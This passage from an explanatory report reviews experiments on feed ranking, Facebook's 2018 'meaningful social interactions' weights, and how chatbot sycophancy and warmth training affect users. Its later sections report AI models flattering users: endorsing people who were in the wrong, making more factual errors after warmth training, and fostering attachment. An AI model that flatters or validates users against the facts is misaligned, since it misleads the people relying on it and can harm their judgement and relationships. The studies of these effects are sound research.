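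On the 100-degree thermometer, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Either effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. But the two experiments are consistent with each other, and the effects also appeared when the researchers asked the question inside the feed. About three quarters of participants reported no impact on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

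The effect on mood seems to have been brief. When asked in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in either.

Piccardi and colleagues, whose experiment Science published in 2025, equate a two-degree change with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison is correct, but it makes the effect sound large mainly because that rise is so slow. On the thermometer, two degrees is the difference between rating the other party 30 and rating it 32.

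Adding and removing hostile posts had effects of similar size in opposite directions, unlike switching X's whole algorithm on and off, perhaps because a week of different posts has a less lasting effect than seven weeks of following new accounts. However, nobody in these experiments saw extra hostile posts and then had them removed. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it is unclear how long the change in feeling lasted.

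Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to three platforms and six months. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people using desktop computers. They randomly assigned 9,386 people either to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives only reordered existing content. One moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and the other also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties. A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The last added news from 95 outlets, matched to the person's interests, which made up to 15% of the feed.

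Averaged over all five, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD, and the gap between feelings toward the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Each ranking was estimated to reduce polarization, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant on their own: those for the ranking that also lowered insults and outrage (0.042 SD) and the ranking that added news (0.044 SD). People felt a little warmer toward the other party and a little cooler toward their own.

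The 0.03 SD in the previous section's example about distress comes from this experiment, but most people would consider the change here an improvement. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being.

The effect on time spent depended on the platform. People used Facebook 22 seconds less per day and Reddit 12 seconds less, but used X 19 seconds more. X's algorithm was probably not the best possible one for keeping people on the site, since an outsider's version kept them there longer. A company can therefore be wrong to assume that any change made for users' benefit will reduce engagement.

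Stray and colleagues named ten outcomes in advance, and only three changed: polarization, time spent on the platforms and people's reports of their experiences there. Those reports got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. Empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not change. Neither did knowledge of the news, even among people whose ranking added news.

The polarization result is fragile. It only just passes the usual test for significance, and when a study tests ten outcomes, at least one is fairly likely to pass by chance. Survey responses also fell from 16,823 at sign-up to 5,700 just before the election and 3,739 in January, though the researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others. But the extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the same rankings might have a larger effect if a platform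 adopted them. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect, partly because people who post would adapt to what the ranking rewarded, though their experiment could not test this.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Ranking a feed for engagement is based on the assumption that people want more of what they react to. In February 2023, researchers tested this by asking 806 American Twitter users to rate posts. Each user rated the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the first ten from a chronological feed, all in random order.

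Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 38%. Reading the algorithm's choices also left people feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD. When asked whether they wanted more posts like these, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (0.06 SD) but its political choices lower (0.18 SD). Users reported these reactions just after reading each post, so the results cannot show whether anyone's attitudes changed for longer.

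The researchers then reranked the same 20 or so posts by what each user said they wanted. The posts at the top became less angry and less hostile, but almost entirely because the ranking dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side did not fall, and the new ranking may have left users more isolated from opposing views.

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) could go further because the social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds. They assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, much as X and Facebook do, and another showed them chronologically. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less weight to the accounts that post most and made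 toxic posts less likely to appear.

After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the increases in moral outrage and political content ranged up to nearly 80%. People with the engagement feed also came to overestimate how much their network disliked the other party.

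One misperception was in the opposite direction. Although these people saw more toxic posts, they underestimated how acceptable others on Bluesky found such posts. The gap between them and the chronological group was about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that readers may take the arguments that often appear under toxic posts as a sign of disapproval.

Participants' own opinions did not become more extreme. On a 100-point scale covering six issues such as abortion and gun control, the engagement and chronological groups differed by less than half a point, and differences larger than about 2 points are unlikely. Bluesky's usual feed is chronological, so this experiment tested switching an algorithm on, as half of the X experiment did. The two results do not necessarily conflict. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in one political direction on X, and a measure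 of extremity can miss such a shift if some people move toward the middle while others move away from it. Bluesky's users also lean left, while on X only Republicans and independents seemed to move.

After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. People logged in about equally often with each feed, but this is weak evidence about whether a calmer feed would drive users away, because the instructions required everyone to log in twice a day and to post or react at least three times a week.

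Jason Burton and two colleagues built a miniature social network and showed about 1,000 people short arguments in different orders. People found the highly engaging arguments interesting and insightful, but were more likely to form polarized and inaccurate beliefs after reading them. Rankings designed to promote agreement or accuracy helped on some topics but not others, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*. Researchers have much more control over a mock platform than over Facebook, but its users have no friends there, no history and no reason to return, so the effects may be larger or smaller on real platforms.

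Stray and colleagues found that the ranking that added news reduced polarization but worsened people's experiences by 0.068 SD, while the one that lowered insults and outrage reduced polarization without significantly worsening their experiences. A ranking can improve one outcome, such as clicks, stated wishes, enjoyment, accurate beliefs or friendlier feelings, while worsening another.

### How minor were these changes?

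Some of these experiments replaced the whole feed, while others changed a part of it that many people would not notice.

| Experiment | Change | People and length | What moved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Whole feed: algorithm off | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, 3 months | Content seen, time spent | Political attitudes, polarization |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Like-minded sources cut by a third | 23,377, 3 months | Content seen, engagement | Eight political attitudes |
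| Gauthier and colleagues | Whole feed: algorithm on or off | 4,965, 7 weeks | On: policy views by 0.12 SD, accounts followed | On: polarization. Off: all attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved or added | 1,256, 7 days | Warmth toward other party by 2 degrees | Likes, reposts, time spent |
| Stray and colleagues | Posts reordered, replaced or added | 9,386, 6 months | Polarization by 0.03 SD, time spent, experiences | Seven of ten main outcomes |
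| Brady and colleagues | Whole feed: three new versions | 2,000, 8 weeks | Content seen, beliefs about others | Extremity of own opinions |

The chronological feeds and the Bluesky feeds were large changes, though they took little work to switch on. Removing reshares or a third of like-minded content is also a large change to what people see. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues came closest to testing a small update, since it mostly affected one post in ten and few people noticed. The two rankings that only reordered posts in the experiment by Stray and colleagues were similarly close. None of the teams tested a routine change that engineers at a social media company might make, such as raising the weight on comments from 3 to 5.

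Larger changes to a feed did not reliably have larger effects on people. Replacing Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed had no measurable effect on attitudes, while moving a tenth of the posts in people's X feeds changed their feelings toward the other party within a week. Piccardi and colleagues moved the posts most likely to affect those feelings, whereas a chronological feed reorders all posts, including those unrelated to politics. Their experiment was also much smaller than the Meta ones, and they recruited only people with a fair amount of politics in their feeds, so the two-degree effect they found could be much smaller among Facebook users in general.

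Feed ranking has well-established and often large effects on what people see and how long they stay. Its effects on what people think or feel are usually small, between zero and about 0.12 SD, and depend on the platform and the question researchers ask. For example, the X experiment changed policy views but not polarization, while the experiment on three platforms changed polarization but not support for violence. The evidence that effects can persist after a ranking change is reversed comes from one experiment on one platform, but the mechanism is plausible, so a company should not assume that undoing an update will also undo its effects on users.

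The experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit could not show platform-wide effects, because nearly everyone outside the sample kept their usual feed. When Facebook changed its ranking for everyone in 2018, by contrast, politicians, newspapers and ordinary users had a reason to post differently.

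## What happened when Facebook changed its ranking for everyone?

On January 11, 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favor posts from friends, family and groups. The company called its goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with one another, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The company had another motive that it publicized less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, as Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021).

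Most of what outsiders know about this change comes from leaked documents. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, shared more than 1,300 of them, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories from them in September 2021, and other news organizations followed in October. The evidence for the point values, the staff warnings, the political parties' complaints and the internal test results comes from journalists' reports on these documents. Many of the documents are posts on the company's internal network. A former employee warned in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that most of the people posting had no part in the decisions they wrote about, and that redacted names and job titles make it hard to tell who did.

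### How the points worked

Facebook assigned points to each kind of interaction and arranged the News Feed to produce as many points as possible. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the values for the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", was worth 5, as was a reshare without added text. A reply to an event invitation was worth 15. A comment, message or reshare was worth 30 if it was "significant", which for a comment meant roughly five different words. The company then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a significant comment between strangers earned 9 points.

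Facebook began giving reactions 5 points in 2017, before MSI, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and showed a stronger response (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*).

Suppose a photo of a friend's new dog has a 20% chance of getting a like and a 1% chance of getting an emoji reaction, while an article about a local tax has a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reaction. If a reaction counts the same as a like, the photo appears first, with a score of 0.21 to the article's 0.14. If a reaction counts as five likes, the article appears first, with a score of 0.30 to the photo's 0.25.

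The formula treated all emoji reactions alike, so the article would rise just as far whether readers hated the tax or loved it. If three quarters of its reactions were angry and Facebook gave those no points, the article would score 0.15 and drop back below the dog post. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click "angry" to signal dislike of a post, although at the time this would have made Facebook show similar posts more often.

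### A little over a month to choose the weights

Facebook's News Feed team adopted the new goal in November 2017 and had a first version of the points by the end of the year. In a December 21 note, staff described trying to choose the weights scientifically "in a little over one month".

Facebook staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, which supported the multipliers for closeness. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet a reshare with enough text got 30 points, as much as a comment. Staff also looked at experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write.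 The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback got people to post, which may differ from how much it meant to them.

Some employees saw a risk in the reaction weight early on. One asked whether it would give the News Feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" (Nieman Lab, 2021). An employee also warned that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." The weight stayed at 5 when MSI launched.

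### Publishers and parties changed what they posted

The change worked by the company's main measures. Internal tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users felt the quality of their feeds had gone down.

That fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, according to the research firm Comscore, so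 he had a commercial reason to want the ranking changed. But a Facebook researcher investigated in November and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. Other popular publishers had the same problem. The link between negative comments and clicks is only a correlation, since a shocking story can attract both.

Most publishers who disliked the ranking had few alternatives of similar size. The Reuters Institute's *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change* drew on interviews with editors and managers at 12 European newspapers and broadcasters. Many were frustrated by Facebook's frequent algorithm changes but still concentrated their social media work on Facebook.

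Political parties told Facebook much the same thing. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

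Ordinary users could also adapt. Until late 2020, a comment of just "yes" or a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people left such comments to push posts up the feed.

### Why a test on a few users misses this

Facebook told CNN that it had run three tests of MSI on some of its users before the launch. Those tests could measure how the new ranking rearranged existing posts, but they could hardly measure how people would change what they posted once everyone had it. If only 1% of a party's followers have the new ranking, the party has little reason to change what it writes until the rest have it too.

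The Polish party's estimate can illustrate how much a test might miss. Suppose the old ranking showed positive and negative posts equally often, and the new one made each negative post one and a half times as likely to appear as a positive one. During the test, half of the party's posts are negative, so negative posts rise from 50% to 60% of what test users see from the party. After the launch, 80% of the party's posts are negative, and they make up 86% of what followers see from it. The test would measure a rise of 10 percentage points, although the full rise after launch would be 36.

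Keeping some users on the old ranking after the launch would not solve the problem either. They would also see the party's new posts, so 80% of what they saw from the party would be negative. Comparing them with everyone else would show a difference of only 6 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the party changed its posts entirely because of the ranking. A company could learn more by launching in one whole country first and comparing it with similar countries, because parties and publishers in the launch country would have a reason to adapt.

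In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely removed ranking from the News Feed for one in 2,000 users. They engaged less, hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow. They also scrolled more and saw more ads, so Facebook earned more from them. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) presents these results as strong evidence against the idea that removing algorithmic recommendations would improve social media.

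The experiment shows that people had a worse time when they lost ranking while everyone else kept it. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, squidgetx, a former employee of an unnamed social media company, explains why removing ranking for everyone could have a different effect. With ranking, a page can publish dozens of dull posts a day with little downside, because the software will hide most of them. The few users without ranking get all of them. If nobody had ranking, pages that posted too much would annoy their followers and might cut back.

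People also choose their friends differently when software filters the posts they see. In an internal presentation from May 2018, a Facebook employee argued that ranking had removed almost all the downside of adding a friend, since people with little in common would rarely see each other's posts. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that colleagues disagreed about the consequences. If the employee was right, someone who loses ranking is left with a list of friends that suited only a ranked feed. People in the X experiment similarly kept the accounts they had followed while the algorithm was on.

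### How "angry" went from five points to none

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on low-quality news, toxic posts and misinformation about politics and health. That April, the company introduced a way to rank posts lower if they attracted an unusual amount of anger, although the documents do not make clear how widely it used this. By July, staff were circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. The company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute because some staff were wary of treating one emotion differently from another. The idea came up again later that year, without success.

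Facebook cut the weight in steps, which Merrill and Oremus dated from the documents.

| Date | Points for "angry" | Points for "love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

The first cut to the angry reaction's weight in 2020 followed research showing that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. After the second cut, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users were as active as before. Facebook also changed other weights and stopped counting single-character comments at about the same time, so the improvement may not have come from this cut alone.

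Reason (2021) objected that press coverage had exaggerated the role of anger, since "love" had the same weight and people used it about 25 times as often. According to a 2020 document, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at 5 points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. The formula therefore did not mostly promote anger. But a post's position depends on its own reactions, and angry reactions were concentrated on the posts that Facebook was trying to limit.

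Facebook's existing safeguards could not always compensate. When the software identified a post as probably harmful, it could halve the post's score. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that some posts scored as high as a billion, so halving their scores still left them at the top.

### Did the change make politics angrier?

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded to the Journal's report by saying, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The company told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account, and that considerable internal and outside research had gone into the change. A spokesperson told FOX Business that engaging with friends and family was better for people's well-being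 than the alternative (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*).

Stone is right that the ranking change cannot have started a long-term trend in partisanship that predates it. But publishers and parties had complained more narrowly that the new ranking rewarded them for posting more negative material, which could be true even though the trend began earlier.

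The documents are good evidence that Facebook used these weights, that employees raised concerns, and that parties blamed the algorithm, but weaker evidence that the parties were right. A party that chose to attack its opponents may find it convenient to blame Facebook, and the 80% figure was one team's estimate of its own posts. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in the share of insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics, but the period measured began before the ranking change, with the clashes over Catalan independence in fall 2017.

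A study by outside researchers, *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026), compared posts from before and after January 2018, using a sample of the public pages and groups that about 1,100 Americans followed. In the first year after the change, the political share of these posts was 15.5% higher than a forecast based on earlier trends, and by the fourth year it was 22.1% higher. These are relative increases, so a share of 18% would have risen to about 21% in the first year. The number of political posts hardly changed. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the new ranking filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but they measured what pages published, not what users saw. The result fits better with pages posting less about other subjects, perhaps because those posts no longer reached many people. When Facebook reduced the visibility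 of political content in 2021, the political share did not measurably fall.

In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw (2025) used Meta's data on shared links. After the update, articles were more likely to reach people whose politics were similar to the sharer's, and less reliable outlets gained engagement relative to more reliable ones. People who saw news that suited their own side also became more likely to reshare it. Shaw argues that this could happen without anyone changing their mind, because people share partisan news more freely when they expect their audience to agree. That would be consistent with the 2020 experiment in which removing reshares had no detectable effect on attitudes.

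Both studies rely on timing, so other events in 2018, such as the American midterm elections, could explain some of their results. Negativity also doesn't always attract engagement. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negative political posts from news organizations in six countries got about 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments than their other political posts. Macdonald, Russell and Hua found the opposite for American congressional candidates, so negative posts may increase engagement for politicians but not for news organizations.

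Facebook's 2018 ranking change probably gave some publishers and political parties a reason to post more divisive material, and some of them probably did. No one knows how much the change added to overall negativity or how it affected what people believed. Facebook introduced it everywhere within a few months, so there was no comparable country without it.

### Who could object, and which number decided

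Anyone at Facebook could object on the internal network, but few people could stop a change. Researchers and the integrity teams, which worked on harmful content, could only propose fixes. Communications and policy staff seem to have had more influence. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that a 2020 proposal to stop recommending highly partisan pages failed after both groups raised concerns about accusations of bias. Staff even consulted the communications team on the final cut to the weight of "angry" reactions, asking whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

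Facebook designed its ranking to increase meaningful social interactions (MSI), and it also used MSI to judge proposals to fix the ranking. One proposal was to reduce a boost for posts that the software expected people to keep resharing and commenting on as they spread. Early tests found that reducing the boost for political and health posts also reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but said the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to Stepanov's memo. A fix that discouraged angry arguments would almost inevitably lower MSI, because each long reply in an argument could earn up to 30 points. A chatbot company has the same problem if it trains a model on thumbs-up ratings and then uses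 those ratings to judge the result.

The ranking team had already concluded in early 2019 that optimizing for MSI no longer did much even to increase how often people visited.

Facebook acted faster when a problem reduced its number of daily users. In April 2018, staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. By the end of September, the company was using a different balance of MSI and video in 11 countries. By contrast, the angry reaction kept some of its weight for about three years after Facebook introduced it, and for more than a year after staff proposed cutting it. It took Facebook until August 2021, more than three and a half years after the launch of MSI, to announce wider tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

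## Does a chatbot's tone change the people who use it?

Facebook's 2018 ranking change was hard to test partly because publishers and political parties could adapt to it. A chatbot writes its own replies instead of ranking other people's posts. Users may ask it for advice about a marriage or a rash, and it may remember what they said last month. A change in tone therefore reaches people more directly than a change in ranking does, and a test on a few users should capture more of the effect. Users can still adapt, though. They may start asking the chatbot things they used to ask a friend, and their ratings can help train the next model.

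Most conversations with chatbots are not intimate. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance. Political posts were a similarly small part of Facebook's feed. But a small share of messages can involve many people. In a survey of 2,028 British adults reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 33% said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year.

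### One conversation with a flattering chatbot

Someone who has fallen out with a sister may ask a chatbot who was in the wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, on conflicts like this.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model over eight turns. One version of the model endorsed whatever the person had done, and the other disapproved. People who got the endorsing version rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75). Judging by those intervals, the effects were roughly 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations, much larger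 than any effect on attitudes in the feed experiments. But people answered right after discussing the conflict, and nobody checked whether they later apologized.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict, then read a single reply. The effects on how right they felt were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the letters contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

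People rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions.

The main limitation is that Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones. They had no neutral version, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as mild approval. A small update would shift a model by only a fraction of the difference between the two. Knowing how often ordinary models approve helps to estimate that fraction. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time.

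If an update raised that share to 56%, five more of every 100 people who were in the wrong would hear that they were right. If those five reacted as people did in the live experiment, each one's feeling of being right would rise by one point, and the average across all 100 would rise by about 0.05 points, or 0.03 SD. That average change is as small as the effect of the new rankings on polarization in the six-month experiment on three platforms.

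A later experiment did include a neutral model. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested 1,099 people on conflict scenarios. Compared with the neutral model, the sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The experiment's questions differed from those in the earlier experiments, so this is not a failed replication. But it suggests that some of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from criticism making people reconsider rather than flattery making them stubborn.

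Telling people about the flattery may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,800 people who discussed a dispute with a sycophantic model. Some saw no label, some a note that the chatbot was not human, and others a warning about sycophancy, with or without a description of its harms. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not change its influence on them.

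### Can a company change only the tone?

One experiment by Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of a reply's tone separately from that of its judgment. Its 804 participants read a reply that either endorsed or condemned their behavior, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The judgment changed how right participants felt they were and how willing they were to make amends. The style had no significant effect on either. In the cover-letter example at the start, this would mean that the exclamation marks are harmless as long as the chatbot still says the letter is too long.

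However, the researchers wrote those replies so that only the style differed. A company that trains a model to be warmer has no such control over what else changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured the side effects in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warmer models the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

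The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. The average increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap widened when the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness or a mistaken belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
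| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 points |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" and never quite deny the claim.

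Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so warmth, rather than the retraining itself, probably caused the warm models' extra mistakes. The warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

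Asking for warmth in a system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects than training for it. But when users stated a mistaken belief, the prompt lowered one model's performance by up to 14 points and another's by up to 12. A company should therefore not assume that a one-line edit to make a model friendlier leaves its accuracy unchanged.

The trade-off between warmth and accuracy is probably avoidable. The researchers used a simple training method that rewarded only warmth, whereas a large company can reward accuracy at the same time. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, combined a more natural tone with fewer false claims. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

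A company could also train a model specifically to change people's minds. That aim is different from making a chatbot friendlier, so research on political persuasion, such as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), is a poor basis for estimating the effect of a small change in style.

### Three weeks of agreement

The effect of a single flattering conversation might wear off by the evening, or a friend might counter it. To test repeated exposure, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Participants assigned to a model had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three versions were GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone. For the neutral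 version, a second pass removed any remaining validating language.

The researchers named four main outcomes in advance, and one of them differed between the groups. People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale (0.19 SD) among those who used the sycophantic model than among those who used the neutral one. The groups did not differ significantly in how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, or how favorably they compared themselves with the average person.

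The finding that gave the paper its title comes from a secondary measure. People who used the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group (0.20 SD). The two groups spent similar amounts of time with others and did not differ in emotional well-being. Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction was lower because people compared their friends with the AI. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, that gap was only 0.13 points, so friends may have come to seem less special.

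This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers did not separately vary how understood people felt. A related experiment with 592 people gives it some support. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, people expected to need more effort (0.18 SD) to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem.

The effects were not concentrated among people with few friends, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. So it may be reasonable to assume that an update shifts outcomes like social satisfaction by a similar small amount for everyone. But a general sample of this size provides little evidence about the few people at risk of delusions.

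### Four weeks with a friendlier model

Kirk and colleagues varied how much a model behaved like a companion. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, and they added or subtracted that pattern while the model wrote. Adding it produced humor, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience, and subtracting it produced formal, distant replies. This method let them set the strength of the behavior precisely, which a system prompt does not.

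The 2,028 people in the survey then each talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and gave only some of the models access to earlier conversations.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

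Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, people who used the warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew. They said they were almost 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, and they thought of the model as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points. They also became 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious.

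Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to like the model less but felt sadder at parting from it, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and trends in one person's ratings over four weeks must be noisy, so multiplying that estimate by a billion users would be a mistake.

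None of this measurably changed people's emotional or social health. The warm and cold groups' scores for emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and well-being, differed by 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Their scores for social health, which covered loneliness and social ties, differed by 0.04 SD in favor of the warm versions, which could be chance (−0.02 to 0.10). These results limit the possible effect more tightly than the Facebook experiments did, but an effect of 0.03 SD in either direction is still possible. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm version, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

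What people talked about had a clearer effect on their health than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed personal matters for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who discussed politics. Giving the chatbot access to past conversations had mostly null effects, even though people readily noticed it. This is somewhat reassuring about memory features, but some ChatGPT users have built up years of conversations, which is much more material than a month of short conversations in a study provides.

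These comparisons put all the warm versions against all the cold ones, a much wider gap than a routine update would create. But several updates in the same direction can add up. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost 1 point a year on a 10-point scale. On the experiment's scale, where 0 is Llama's ordinary manner and 1 is the warmest version, the median 2025 model was at 0.28. Attachment peaked at 0.5 because people found the warmest version off-putting. If that result holds for other models, making a typical 2025 chatbot a little warmer would have moved it toward the level where people get most attached.

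### Do people who use chatbots more become lonelier?

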